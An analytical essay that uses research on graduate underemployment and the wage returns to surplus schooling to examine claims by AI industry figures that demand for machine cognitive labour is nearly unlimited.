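# What graduate underemployment research suggests about real demand for machine cognitive labour

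## The claim that demand for intelligence is nearly unlimited

Graduate underemployment occurs when university graduates work in jobs that do not typically require a degree. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the rate among recent US graduates at 42.5 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, according to Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*. Economists have studied underemployment since the 1970s, mostly to find out whether rich countries send too many people to university.

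The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) expect to sell roughly as much intelligence as they can supply, and they are ordering data centres on that basis. Yet about four in ten recent graduates have jobs that do not require their degrees. If employers have no use for these graduates' training, it is not obvious why they would pay for far more machine thinking.

Graduate underemployment may be compatible with nearly unlimited demand for intelligence. Perhaps the graduates lack what employers want or cost too much, or perhaps buying a machine's work is different from hiring a person. Whether underemployment counts against the claim depends first on what "demand for intelligence" means, and people who use the phrase rarely define it.

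### Cognitive labour and two elasticities

Cognitive labour is work, such as drafting a contract, that produces information or decisions and needs no physical presence. Machine cognition is the cognitive labour that AI systems do. Developers mostly sell it by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. If cutting the price of legal memos by one per cent increases orders by two per cent, the elasticity is two (strictly minus two, but economists usually drop the sign). Demand is elastic when the figure exceeds one, in which case total spending rises as the price falls.

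The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another in production. A power station that can burn either gas or oil switches to whichever is cheaper, so the elasticity between the two fuels is high. An air force needs a pilot for every plane, so the elasticity between pilots and planes is close to zero. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

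A textbook rule that goes back to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks connects the two. For a competitive industry that can buy its other inputs at a constant price, the price elasticity of demand for one input is

(1 − s) × σ + s × η

where s is that input's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution between it and the other inputs, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product. Suppose machine cognition makes up a tenth of the cost of a lawsuit, with σ at 0.5 and η at 1.5. The elasticity of demand for machine cognition is then 0.45 + 0.15, or 0.6. Clients in this example respond strongly to cheaper lawsuits, and law firms still spend less on AI as its price drops, because the AI was never the expensive part.

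### Three readings of "unlimited"

At least three claims go under the name of unlimited demand for intelligence:

- Rising spending: as the price of intelligence falls, buyers spend more on it in total.
- Lasting value: each added unit of intelligence stays about as valuable as the units before it.
- Some use: every unit finds some buyer at some price above zero.

Lasting value is by far the strongest of these, and some use is the weakest. A simple demand curve shows how much they differ. Let the quantity bought be Q = A × p^(−ε), where p is the price, ε is a constant elasticity and A sets the size of the market. The table gives the effects of a tenfold price cut, then the price sellers would have to accept to sell a thousand times as much.

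| Elasticity (ε) | Quantity after a tenfold price cut | Spending after a tenfold price cut | Price needed to sell 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 times | about a third | a millionth of the old price |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | a thousandth |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | about 3 times | a hundredth |

Some use holds in every row because the price never reaches zero. Rising spending holds only in the last row, and lasting value holds in none. Even with elastic demand, the last unit of a thousandfold supply is worth one per cent of what a unit used to be worth. It would keep half its value only if the elasticity were at least about ten. These figures are based on a fixed demand curve, and demand can shift outwards as an economy grows or as firms discover new uses. But rising spending does not show that another billion artificial workers would each be as useful as the first.

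### Who makes the claim

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made the claim about spending most plainly. In July 2025 he told Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, that if AI became ten times cheaper, people would want to use it thirty times as much "or whatever" (The Japan Times, 2025). Taken literally, that is a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5. Earlier that year Altman had written that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months and that lower prices lead to much more use, as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*. By March 2026 he was describing intelligence as a future utility that customers would buy on a meter, like water, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026).

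In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), his colleague Sarah Friar argued that demand grows because more work becomes worth doing when useful intelligence gets cheaper. She also wrote that customers want a resolved support issue or a reviewed contract, not tokens for their own sake, and that the price that matters to them is the cost of a successful result, including retries and human oversight. This is sensible, but if human oversight makes up most of the cost of a reviewed contract, an 80 per cent cut in token prices, which OpenAI had just made on one of its models, lowers the cost of the contract by much less.

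Others go further than Altman. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, considers AI demand "almost unlimited" and energy the only real limit, according to The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’*. Son estimated in July 2026 that meeting AI demand would take $5 trillion a year, as Ono (2026) reported in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*. The heads of Alphabet and Amazon told investors in mid-2026 that their companies were short of capacity, in remarks that Tunguz collects in *There’s not enough AI*.

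All these people sell AI, sell what it runs on or invest in it. They may still be right, but their evidence is mostly that customers want more than suppliers can deliver at today's price. Even with such a shortage, the value of AI could fall steeply once supply catches up. In November 2026, Altman warned chipmakers that AI developers have "some limited amount of demand" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). He meant that too many suppliers were counting on the same few buyers, and he still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run.

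The most famous image in this debate is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, used in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His view is more careful than the image suggests. The essay describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks on whatever a person could do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he returned to the idea, now with 50 million geniuses, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that such systems might arrive within one or two years.

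The essay accepts that there would be limits to how useful the geniuses could be. Amodei proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. He lists five factors that limit those returns: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so cleverer physicists would not obviously do much better.

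He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The successful projects often had small budgets. This is a case for the lasting value of intelligence, but only in biology and only for people of exceptional talent.

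When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026, Patel was the more enthusiastic of the two. He said he would buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses, and that if banks and drug companies did not want to hire the geniuses, they would start their own companies. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing would bring in substantially more than $300 billion. He found it hard to imagine that the industry would not earn trillions before 2030, but he denied that even a country of geniuses would be an "infinitely compelling product". He said that the size of the economy limits what anyone can spend, and that a company that buys its computing a year too early goes bankrupt.

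### The appeal to Jevons

Many people who expect demand to keep up with supply cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had increased Britain's consumption of coal, although each task now took less of it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has applied the idea to both labour and AI tokens. In April 2026 he argued that as AI makes legal and financial work cheaper, clients order more of it and the professions grow. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023 while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and Slok called this the paradox in action.

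The paradox occurs when demand is elastic. Suppose a better engine halves the coal needed for a unit of work, and coal is the only cost, so the price of work also halves. If the elasticity of demand for work is two, customers buy four times as much of it, and the engines burn twice as much coal as before. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 1.4 times as much work, and coal consumption falls by almost 30 per cent. The paradox is not evidence that demand for any particular thing is elastic, so anyone who applies it to AI still needs an estimate of the elasticity.

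Estimates of the price elasticity of demand are modest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the short-run elasticity for language models just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for Jevons effects. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut raises spending by about a quarter, whereas Altman's figures imply that it would triple. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reported flat spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, while token prices were falling about 13-fold a year. This implies an elasticity of about one, not one nearing zero, as Kedrosky concludes. If it were near zero, spending would fall almost as fast as the price. He acknowledges that OpenRouter is only a slice of the market.

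The doubling that Slok cites has a different weakness, which is that models improved a great deal over the same period. Buyers may have spent more because the product got better, and we could not infer the elasticity from such a rise. For the professions, Angelo asks whether cheap legal memos will meet demand that nobody was serving, or whether lawyers were already meeting most of it. Past automation offers evidence for both sides. Accounting software eliminated bookkeeping jobs, for example, while the accounting industry as a whole grew.

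### Cowen's case that other things are scarcer

The economist Tyler Cowen is the best-known sceptic, and like Amodei he starts from the marginal returns to intelligence. His blog, Marginal Revolution, reproduced Amodei's passage on the subject in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). In conversation with Patel that autumn, Cowen imagined an economy with, say, five factors of production. If one of them, intelligence, increases greatly, he said, the other four "become a lot more binding" and the value of still more intelligence falls. He noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. Economists have since modelled this kind of bottleneck formally.

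In the written version of his argument, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen gives the example of drug development. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. He also argues that in some kinds of joint work the weakest performer determines how well the whole group does, and that once AI is good enough, the weakest performer will be a human. Because people's wages rise only modestly with IQ, he infers that more IQ in the system does not raise productivity dramatically. He insists that his argument does not depend on pessimism about what AI models can do. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, whereas Amodei told Patel that the whole economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year.

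Critics of the interview said Cowen commits a "lump of intelligence" fallacy. They were comparing his argument to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every new worker takes a job from somebody else. In their view, Cowen tacitly treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, when it is probably unlimited.

Cowen needs only diminishing returns to deny that added intelligence has lasting value, and he can still accept that spending will rise and that every unit will find some use. The reply is unfair to him because he doesn't need demand to be fixed, which would mean an elasticity of zero. A better version of the reply is that the other four factors can change. Enough intelligence might design power stations or improve the way clinical trials work. Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence at first, until it is gradually used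 to get round them. He and Cowen agree about the limits but disagree about how fast they will loosen.

Cowen is least convincing on population, the closest historical parallel to an increase in the supply of minds. He told Patel he was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the rate of growth, but he agreed that the world economy could not have reached its present size with a tenth of its people. He called this relationship "oddly asymmetric". If fewer minds would have left the economy so much smaller, he needs a further argument for why more minds would add so little.

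### The argument from graduates

A different route to Cowen's sort of conclusion starts from intelligence that the economy already has and does not use. Neither Cowen nor his critics take it. It is a reconstruction of a thought that the underemployment figures prompt, and it has five premises:

1. Much graduate schooling goes unused at work.
2. It goes unused because the jobs cannot use it.
3. Schooling stands for ability.
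4. Demand for that ability does not grow to absorb the supply.
5. Machine cognition resembles graduate labour.

Therefore, demand for machine cognition will be limited too.

A history graduate who stocks shelves does not use her degree. If the second premise is true of her, this is because shelf-stocking has no use for a degree, rather than because her employer is slow to notice her talents or she lives in the wrong town. If her degree also reflects real ability, some intelligence is going unused. One such graduate might only be waiting for the right job, so the argument also needs the premise about growth in demand. The last premise extends the result from people to machines.

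Each step of the argument from graduate underemployment can fail on its own. If a graduate's degree certified little beyond persistence, her underemployment would show nothing about the demand for intelligence. Employers may also create graduate jobs once graduates are plentiful, which would make the surplus temporary. Someone on Amodei's side could object to the comparison with machines too, because his evidence for high returns concerns the few scientists who make major discoveries, and they could be in severe shortage even while ordinary graduates are in surplus. Cowen's remark about IQ and wages is the closest published argument, but it compares people of different ability who all have work, while the argument from graduates concerns people whose jobs don't use their ability.

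Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion that demand is "limited" is vague. It most weakens the claim of lasting value, because idle training is a plain case of an added unit being worth less than the units before it. The claim of some use is harder to challenge. The history graduate earns a wage, and the question is whether her employer pays anything extra for the schooling that the job does not need. A count of underemployed graduates cannot by itself test the claim of rising spending, because it records how much graduate labour employers use at prevailing wages, and estimating an elasticity requires at least two prices.

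## How graduate underemployment is defined and counted

The argument from graduate underemployment starts from the premise that much of graduates' schooling goes unused at work. Researchers cannot observe unused schooling directly, so they count people whose education, skills or hours do not fit their jobs. The total depends a good deal on who decides what a job requires.

### One barista, four mismatches

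Graduate underemployment means having a degree but working in a job that doesn't require one, as when a chemistry graduate works in a coffee shop. It is narrower than overeducation, which means having more schooling than a job requires, at any level. Someone with a PhD in a post that needs only a bachelor's degree is overeducated but doesn't count as an underemployed graduate, because the job still requires a degree.

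The barista is probably also overskilled, meaning that she has more skill than her job uses, but her degree does not guarantee this. If she barely passed her courses, remembers little of them and finds the morning rush as much as she can handle, she is only overeducated. A colleague who left school at eighteen and ran a restaurant for ten years is overskilled but not overeducated.

Her work also has nothing to do with chemistry, which economists call a field-of-study mismatch. If she moved to the personnel department of a bank that hires only graduates, she would no longer be overeducated but would still be mismatched. Field-of-study mismatch is a poor measure of unused intelligence, because she might think as hard at the bank as she would in a laboratory.

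Finally, she works fewer hours than she wants. People often call this underemployment too, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracks it in its U-6 series. A full-time contract at the coffee shop would fix this but not the other mismatches.

### Who decides what a job requires

*How Useful Is the Concept of Skills Mismatch?* (McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond, 2017) reviews a decade of research and compares the three main ways economists determine the schooling a job requires.

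The most common method is to ask workers what qualification a person would need to get their job, or to do it. A barista, for example, would answer that she needs none. Workers know their own jobs, but McGuinness and colleagues give two reasons why their answers may understate overeducation. Apathetic workers are less likely to respond, and some respondents exaggerate what their jobs demand. The wording also matters, since more graduates say they needed a degree to get their job than to do it.

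The realised matches method compares a worker's schooling with the average or most common schooling in the occupation, without examining the work itself. It counts a barista with a chemistry degree as overeducated because most baristas have no degree. The method can err in either direction. In an occupation that has become harder, older workers hired under older standards pull the average down, so young graduates look overeducated even if they need everything they learned. Conversely, if enough graduates became baristas, a degree would become the usual schooling for the job, and the chemistry graduate would no longer count as overeducated, even though the work was the same.

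An older version of this method counted people as overeducated only if their schooling exceeded the occupation's average by more than one standard deviation. The meta-analysis *Overeducation in the labor market* (2000) found that, of four definitions in use, only the one based on variation in schooling within occupations gave clearly lower rates. This is partly a result of the definition itself, because if schooling within each occupation followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of workers would count as overeducated, whatever their jobs required.

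The third method is job analysis, in which experts study occupations and assign a level of schooling to each. It is expensive, so few countries have good data. The assessments also go out of date. If an occupation has become more demanding since the last assessment, its graduates will wrongly appear overeducated, and if software has simplified it, some overeducation will be missed. Experts also assign a single level to a whole occupation. The BLS uses the schooling that a newcomer needs, which may be too low for senior people in the same occupation.

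The choice of method has a large effect on the estimate. In a study of eight European countries cited in the review by McGuinness and colleagues, 9.6 per cent of Austrian workers were overeducated by their own account and 1.1 per cent by realised matches. But across all the Austrian estimates in the review, the average is higher for realised matches (37 per cent) than for workers' own answers (21 per cent). Spain had the highest overeducation in the European Union by job analysis and the third lowest by realised matches.

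The review collected 241 estimates from 37 countries, and the three methods give similar averages: 24.2 per cent from workers' answers, 26.1 per cent from realised matches and 25.2 per cent from job analysis. "About a quarter" is therefore a fair summary of what economists have published, but it is a poor guide to any particular country because the methods agree only on average. In the same order, they give 61, 29 and 11 per cent for Denmark and 2, 37 and 28 per cent for Estonia, with each figure based on one or two estimates. The collection also mixes surveys of graduates with surveys of all workers.

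Differences between surveys cannot explain all of this, because the rate also changes when researchers apply different rules to the same people. *Rethinking Underemployment* (Strohl, Morris and colleagues, 2026) applied several rules to US census data for 2018 to 2022, covering full-time workers aged 25 to 54 whose highest degree was a bachelor's.

| Rule | When a graduate is not underemployed | Underemployed |
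|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | The BLS says that newcomers to the occupation need a bachelor's degree | 37% |
| Majority | More than half of the people in the occupation have a degree | 32% |
| Plurality | Graduates outnumber each less educated group in the occupation | 24% |
| Entry requirement plus pay | The BLS says so, or the graduate earns well above what less educated people in the occupation earn | 22% |

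The BLS treats advertising sales as a job for people with a high-school diploma, although about 70 per cent of advertising sales agents have degrees. A graduate in that job is underemployed by the entry rule but well matched by the majority and plurality rules. Among flight attendants, 45 per cent have a degree, 41 per cent have some college education and 14 per cent have a high-school diploma or less, so a graduate flight attendant is underemployed by the majority rule but not by the plurality rule. A graduate barista is underemployed by all four rules. The dispute over the American rate is therefore mostly about people like sales agents and flight attendants, whose jobs plainly make some use of an education.

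### Spare schooling and spare skill

Overskilling seems a better measure than overeducation of whether intelligence goes unused. McGuinness and colleagues measured how far the two overlap using the 2014 European Skills and Jobs Survey, which covered adult employees across the European Union. Only 44 per cent of overeducated workers reported that they had more skill than their jobs needed when they were hired, and 18 per cent reported that they lacked some of the necessary skills. By the time of the survey, the overskilled share had risen to 60 per cent, presumably because people learn on the job faster than their duties grow.

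At the time of the survey, 10 per cent of all employees were both overeducated and overskilled. Together with the 60 per cent figure, this implies that roughly 17 in every 100 employees were overeducated, seven of whom were not overskilled. Another 26 had the right level of education for their jobs but more skill than they used.

A count of overeducated people overstates idle ability among those it includes, because some of their extra qualifications do not reflect extra ability. It also misses most people who say their abilities are going to waste, many of whom are not graduates. The wasted abilities are often ones that matter for cognitive labour. In the same survey, highly overskilled workers tended to have too little opportunity to use their literacy and problem-solving skills.

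These are self-reports, and people may overrate their skills or count talents that have nothing to do with work. Most surveys also leave unclear whether the spare skill came from school, experience or natural ability. Still, it is plausible that skills go unused, because the OECD notes in *Why skills use matters* that how much people use their skills depends partly on how employers design jobs and divide up tasks.

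The latest large international source is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, conducted in 2022 and 2023. According to the OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, on average 23 per cent of employees aged 25 to 65 had a higher qualification than someone applying for their job today would usually need. About 26 per cent said they had more skill than their job required, and 38 per cent worked outside their field of study.

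Countries can rank very differently on overqualification and overskilling. In Japan 35 per cent of workers were overqualified, one of the highest rates, but only 9 per cent felt overskilled, the lowest rate. In the United States 39 per cent felt overskilled. Some of this difference may come from modesty, with people in different countries judging themselves by different standards. England had the highest rate of overqualification, 37 per cent, but Kernohan, in *The scourge of “overqualification”*, warns that response rates were around 40 per cent against a target of 70 per cent.

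### The New York Fed's count

The American underemployment figures that newspapers quote most often come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Underemployment in the Early Careers of College Graduates following the Great Recession* (Abel and Deitz, 2018) describes the method. It uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database for which people in each occupation choose, from twelve levels, the education someone would need "if someone were being hired to perform this job". An occupation counts as a college job if more than 50 per cent choose a bachelor's degree or higher. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, who work in other jobs, excluding anyone in the military or still studying.

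The 50 per cent cut-off looks arbitrary, but few occupations fall near it, because respondents mostly agree on whether their job needs a degree. A shift from 49 to 51 per cent of respondents choosing a degree would move every graduate in an occupation from underemployed to well matched. A greater weakness is that whole occupations are classified together, so a secretary who runs a company's budget counts the same as one who books flights. And because the question is about hiring, an occupation counts as a college job when employers insist on a degree that the work does not need, which hides some unused schooling.

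The bank's update for the third quarter of 2026 put underemployment among recent graduates, aged 22 to 27, at 42.5 per cent and unemployment at 5.2 per cent, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The underemployment rate counts only graduates with jobs, so of every 1,000 recent graduates in the labour force, about 52 were unemployed, 403 had jobs that do not require a degree and 545 had jobs that do.

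*The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates* (Wildavsky, 2026) reports the New York Fed's estimate that 34 per cent of graduates of all working ages were underemployed in June 2026. Wildavsky mainly disputes two higher figures published in 2024 by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute. They found that 52 per cent of graduates were underemployed a year after finishing their degrees and 45 per cent after ten years. He objects that they left out everyone who had gone on to a further degree, about 38 per cent of all graduates, including doctors and lawyers. If none of these people were underemployed, a rate of 45 per cent among the other 62 per cent would come to 28 per cent of all graduates. Some people with further degrees surely are underemployed, so the overall rate should be higher than 28 per cent, and the New York Fed's 34 per cent, which includes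 them, is believable.

Few underemployed graduates work as baristas. Abel and Deitz examined the jobs that recent graduates held between 2009 and 2013, after a severe recession, and summarised the results in *Working as a Barista After College Is Not as Common* (2016) on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. About 45 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed, but only 9 per cent worked in low-skilled service jobs such as waiting tables, serving coffee or running a till. A quarter of underemployed graduates, the largest group, did office and administrative work. About 40 per cent of the underemployed were in the four best-paid categories of non-college work, which include managers and supervisors, compared with 18 per cent of young workers without degrees.

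Much graduate schooling goes unused, but less than the headline rate suggests. The official count gives the same weight to a barista with a chemistry degree and an office supervisor with a history degree. The barista uses almost none of her degree, while the supervisor probably uses some of hers, even though her employer could have hired someone without one.

### Whether the rate has risen

Strohl and colleagues report that since the New York Fed's series began in 1990, the underemployment rate has stayed between 31 and 35 per cent for all graduates and between 38 and 48 per cent for recent graduates. The rate for recent graduates fell from a high level in the early 1990s to a low around 2000, then climbed above 46 per cent in 2014. By the end of 2023 it had fallen to 40.3 per cent. It reached 42.5 per cent at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020 according to the New York Fed. Quartz (2026)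 reported a rate of 41.5 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, and it has since returned to 42.5 per cent. The recent rise is small, and the rate is still well below its peaks.

Other rich countries do not show a general upward trend either. *Overeducation in the labor market* found no sign that mismatch had increased significantly over the previous twenty years. *Skill Mismatches, Concepts, Measurement and Policy Approaches* (McGuinness, 2022) reported that overeducation rose in 13 of 27 EU countries between 2000 and 2011 and was flat or falling in the other 14. In the OECD's survey, the average rate of overqualification rose from 21 per cent in the early 2010s to 23 per cent in 2023.

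Some of this stability may come from the measurement method. With realised matches, the standard rises as graduates fill an occupation, which tends to hold the rate steady. The New York Fed's series has the opposite problem, a fixed standard. In their 2018 paper, Abel and Deitz applied a single edition of O*NET to more than two decades, which assumes that each occupation's schooling requirements stayed the same throughout. If some occupations came to need degrees during that time, the early figures are too low, because graduates in those jobs count as well matched even in the years before the jobs needed degrees. Underemployment would then have fallen by more, or risen by less, than the series suggests.

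### What a steady rate implies about demand

The number of graduates in rich countries has grown a great deal since 1990, so a steady underemployment rate means that many more graduates now work in degree-level jobs. Suppose a country has 30 million graduates and a third are underemployed, so 20 million have degree-level jobs. If the number of graduates doubles and the rate stays the same, 40 million have degree-level jobs. If graduates still held only 20 million of those jobs, the rate would be 67 per cent. Actual rates have not risen like that, which is hard to reconcile with the view that graduates are underemployed because the number of degree-level jobs is fixed.

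The number of graduates in college jobs can double without the amount of clever work doubling. If a branch manager who left school at eighteen retires and the bank hires a business graduate to replace him, one more graduate has a college job but the work is the same. We can also learn little from the record of graduate employment about what would happen if the supply of machine cognition multiplied within a few years, because universities add graduates gradually and employers have had years to adjust to each addition.

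The level of the rate is even harder to interpret. A rate of one third could mean that every graduate spends the first third of a career in jobs that do not need a degree, or that a third of graduates never leave such jobs. Only the second looks like a lasting lack of demand. The evidence suggests a mixture. Among Americans who graduated around the low point of the recession, 48 per cent were in college jobs at age 22 or 23 and 59 per cent at 26 or 27, and the share in low-skilled service work halved. McGuinness and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which half of the overeducated workers had a suitable job a year later, and a Belgian one in which much of the overeducation persisted. The Strada figures, despite their omission, are discouraging, because the rate was 45 per cent both five and ten years after graduation.

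Graduates can also be in the wrong jobs while suitable ones are vacant. In a 2010 European survey, 47 per cent of firms that recruited graduates reported difficulty finding suitable candidates. McGuinness notes that roughly half of these firms also admitted to uncompetitive pay or poor personnel management, so the true shortage was smaller. But if some employers cannot find suitable graduates, part of the underemployment comes from poor matching rather than too few jobs.

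We can't tell how much underemployment reflects weak demand without knowing how much poor matching alone produces, and nobody has a good estimate of that. In *More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed*, Abel told Poets&Quants for Undergrads that about a third of graduates are underemployed at every point in the business cycle, but that it's "not really clear" what the rate should be.

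Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. Recent graduates did markedly better than usual only during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Abel and Deitz connect this with research by Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand, who argue that businesses hired many graduates to adapt to new information technology and needed fewer of them once the technology had matured. Many graduates then moved down into jobs that less educated people had been doing. If this account is right, demand for cognitive skill fell after 2000 while the supply of graduates was still growing.

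## What employers pay for schooling a job does not require

A barista with a chemistry degree usually earns more than a barista without one. She also earns less than a chemistry graduate who works as a chemist. The first gap means that the second premise of the argument from graduates, that schooling goes unused because the jobs cannot use it, is not strictly true. If it were, a café would pay both baristas the same. Economists have argued for four decades about the size and causes of both gaps.

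### An equation with three kinds of schooling

Economists usually estimate the value of schooling with an equation that Jacob Mincer published in 1974. It relates the logarithm of a worker's pay to years of schooling and years of experience. If the coefficient on schooling is 0.08, each extra year of schooling goes with roughly 8 per cent more pay. The equation does not include the worker's job, so it predicts the same pay for a barista and a chemist who have the same schooling and experience.

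Duncan and Hoffman (1981), in *The incidence and wage effects of overeducation*, divided schooling into three parts:

ln w = a + r × R + s × S + m × M + controls

Here w is the hourly wage, R is the years of schooling the job requires, S is the worker's years of surplus schooling and M is the worker's years of missing schooling. A worker with 16 years of schooling in a job that requires 12 has R = 12, S = 4 and M = 0. A worker with 12 years in a job that requires 16 has R = 16, S = 0 and M = 4. The controls are characteristics such as experience and sex. The coefficients r, s and m are the returns to R, S and M. If s were equal to r and m were equal to −r, only total schooling would matter and the equation would reduce to Mincer's.

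In Duncan and Hoffman's 1976 data, 42 per cent of workers had more schooling than their jobs required, and each surplus year raised pay by 3 per cent. *Overeducation and Mismatch in the Labor Market* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2011) averages the many estimates that followed. *Nash Bargaining and the Wage Consequences of Educational Mismatches* (Hartog and Sattinger, 2012) reports those averages as a pay gain of 8.9 per cent for each required year and 4.3 per cent for each surplus year, and a loss of 3.6 per cent for each year a worker falls short.

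The table applies these averages to four workers, assuming that someone with 12 years of schooling earns $20 an hour in a job that requires 12.

| | Job that requires 12 years | Job that requires 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with 12 years of schooling | $20.00 | $24.72 |
| Worker with 16 years of schooling | $23.75 | $28.55 |

The graduate in the job that requires 12 years of schooling earns 19 per cent more than her colleague and 17 per cent less than the matched graduate, so she gets a little under half of what her degree would have added in a job that needed it. She also earns about a dollar less than the worker without a degree who got the graduate job, so by these estimates the job affects pay slightly more than the schooling does.

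Iakovlev (2026), in *Skill vs Education Types of Labour Mismatch and Their Association with Earnings*, describes a review by Joop Hartog that covered 45 sets of results from five countries, with data from 1969 to 1992. In every set, workers earned something for a year of schooling beyond what their job required, but less than for a required year, however researchers had decided what a job required.

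The size of the surplus return is less certain. In *Overeducation in the labor market*, Wim Groot and Henriëtte Maassen van den Brink reported an average of only 3.0 per cent, but that figure pooled two different comparisons. Most of the studies controlled for required schooling, which compares an overeducated worker with colleagues in the same sort of job. A few controlled for the worker's total schooling instead, which compares her with equally educated people in more demanding jobs and naturally gives a negative number. The studies that controlled for required schooling averaged 4.5 per cent.

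Groot and Maassen van den Brink also found that the return to surplus schooling fell from 4.6 per cent in data from the 1970s to 1.4 per cent in data from the 1990s. They suggested that overeducation had become concentrated among less able workers. Pooling the estimates may explain part of the fall, because all the negative ones come from data collected in 1980 or later.

### Three theories of the surplus return

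Human capital theory, which Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, holds that schooling gives people skills that make them more productive. Employers adapt to the workers they can get. A café owner who can hire chemists cheaply might start roasting her own beans or selling a bottled cold brew that needs careful testing. On this view, pay depends on the worker's schooling, not the job, so a surplus year should pay the same as a required year. Both graduates in the table would earn $28.55.

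Lester Thurow's 1975 job competition model treats productivity as a property of the job. Employers rank applicants in a queue by how much they would cost to train, and use education to estimate that cost. A degree moves someone towards the front of the queue, but whoever is hired gets the rate for the job. Surplus schooling should therefore add nothing to pay, and both workers in the 12-year job would earn $20.

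In assignment models, which Michael Sattinger helped develop, output depends on which worker does which job. A graduate may produce more than a school-leaver even in an undemanding job, but her advantage is greater in a demanding one. A year of schooling beyond what the job requires should then raise pay, but by less than a required year.

The averages of 4.3 and 8.9 per cent favour the assignment models, and Hartog and Sattinger say that economists generally read the evidence this way. But almost any figure between zero and 8.9 in place of 4.3 would have fitted the models' prediction, so the estimates are stronger evidence against the two extreme theories than for any particular assignment model.

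The theories disagree about what happens when an employer adds intelligence to a fixed job. If Thurow is right, the café could staff its counter entirely with chemists and sell the same amount of coffee, and the second premise would be true. If human capital theory is right, the premise is false, because employers soon redesign jobs around the abilities available. In an assignment model, more ability helps somewhat in an unchanged job, but much of its value depends on moving it to a more demanding job or making the job more demanding. By the averages above, a year of schooling keeps a little under half its value in a job that doesn't require it, so the premise is about half right.

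That fraction applies only to modest surpluses, because the surplus return is estimated from workers with one to perhaps six more years of schooling than their jobs require. It implies that ten surplus years would raise a barista's pay by 54 per cent, which is hard to believe, because at some point more schooling would stop making her better at the job. The equation assumes a constant percentage return, so we cannot use it to find that point or to estimate what a café would pay for a barista with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner.

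### Why the café might pay more anyway

A positive surplus return does not prove that the job uses the schooling, because wages also depend on bargaining. In Hartog and Sattinger's model, workers and employers meet at random and each side has a fallback. The worker's fallback is the lowest wage she would accept rather than keep looking, which economists call her reservation wage. The employer's is the least income it would accept rather than leave the post open. If they strike a deal, they divide whatever output remains after covering both fallbacks:

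wage = worker's fallback + worker's share × (output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)

Suppose that either barista would produce $30 an hour, that the café's fallback is $6, and that the two sides split the remainder equally. The barista without a degree would accept $14, so $10 remains and she earns $19. The chemist has better prospects elsewhere and would accept nothing below $18, so $6 remains and she earns $21. She is paid about 10 per cent more than her colleague for the same output. The café would prefer the cheaper barista, but when the chemist applies, hiring her is better than waiting.

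The model also predicts, without relying on the café example, that workers who take a job below their schooling lose more pay than others gain by getting a job above theirs. In European survey data for 1994 to 2001, the loss was 20 per cent and the gain 15 per cent, which fits the prediction. But in both of the large averages of published studies, the gain is slightly bigger than the loss. Hartog and Sattinger present their model as only one possible explanation.

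Overeducated workers may also earn less because they differ from matched workers in ways that surveys miss. McGuinness reports that overeducated workers earn on average 13.5 per cent less than people with the same schooling in matched jobs, based on 61 estimates, and that the average penalty for overskilling is 7.5 per cent. The overeducation penalty is about what the averages above imply for someone with three surplus years of schooling. But if less capable graduates tend to end up in lesser jobs, they would have earned less in any job, and part of the penalty comes from their lower ability rather than from how much schooling the job can use.

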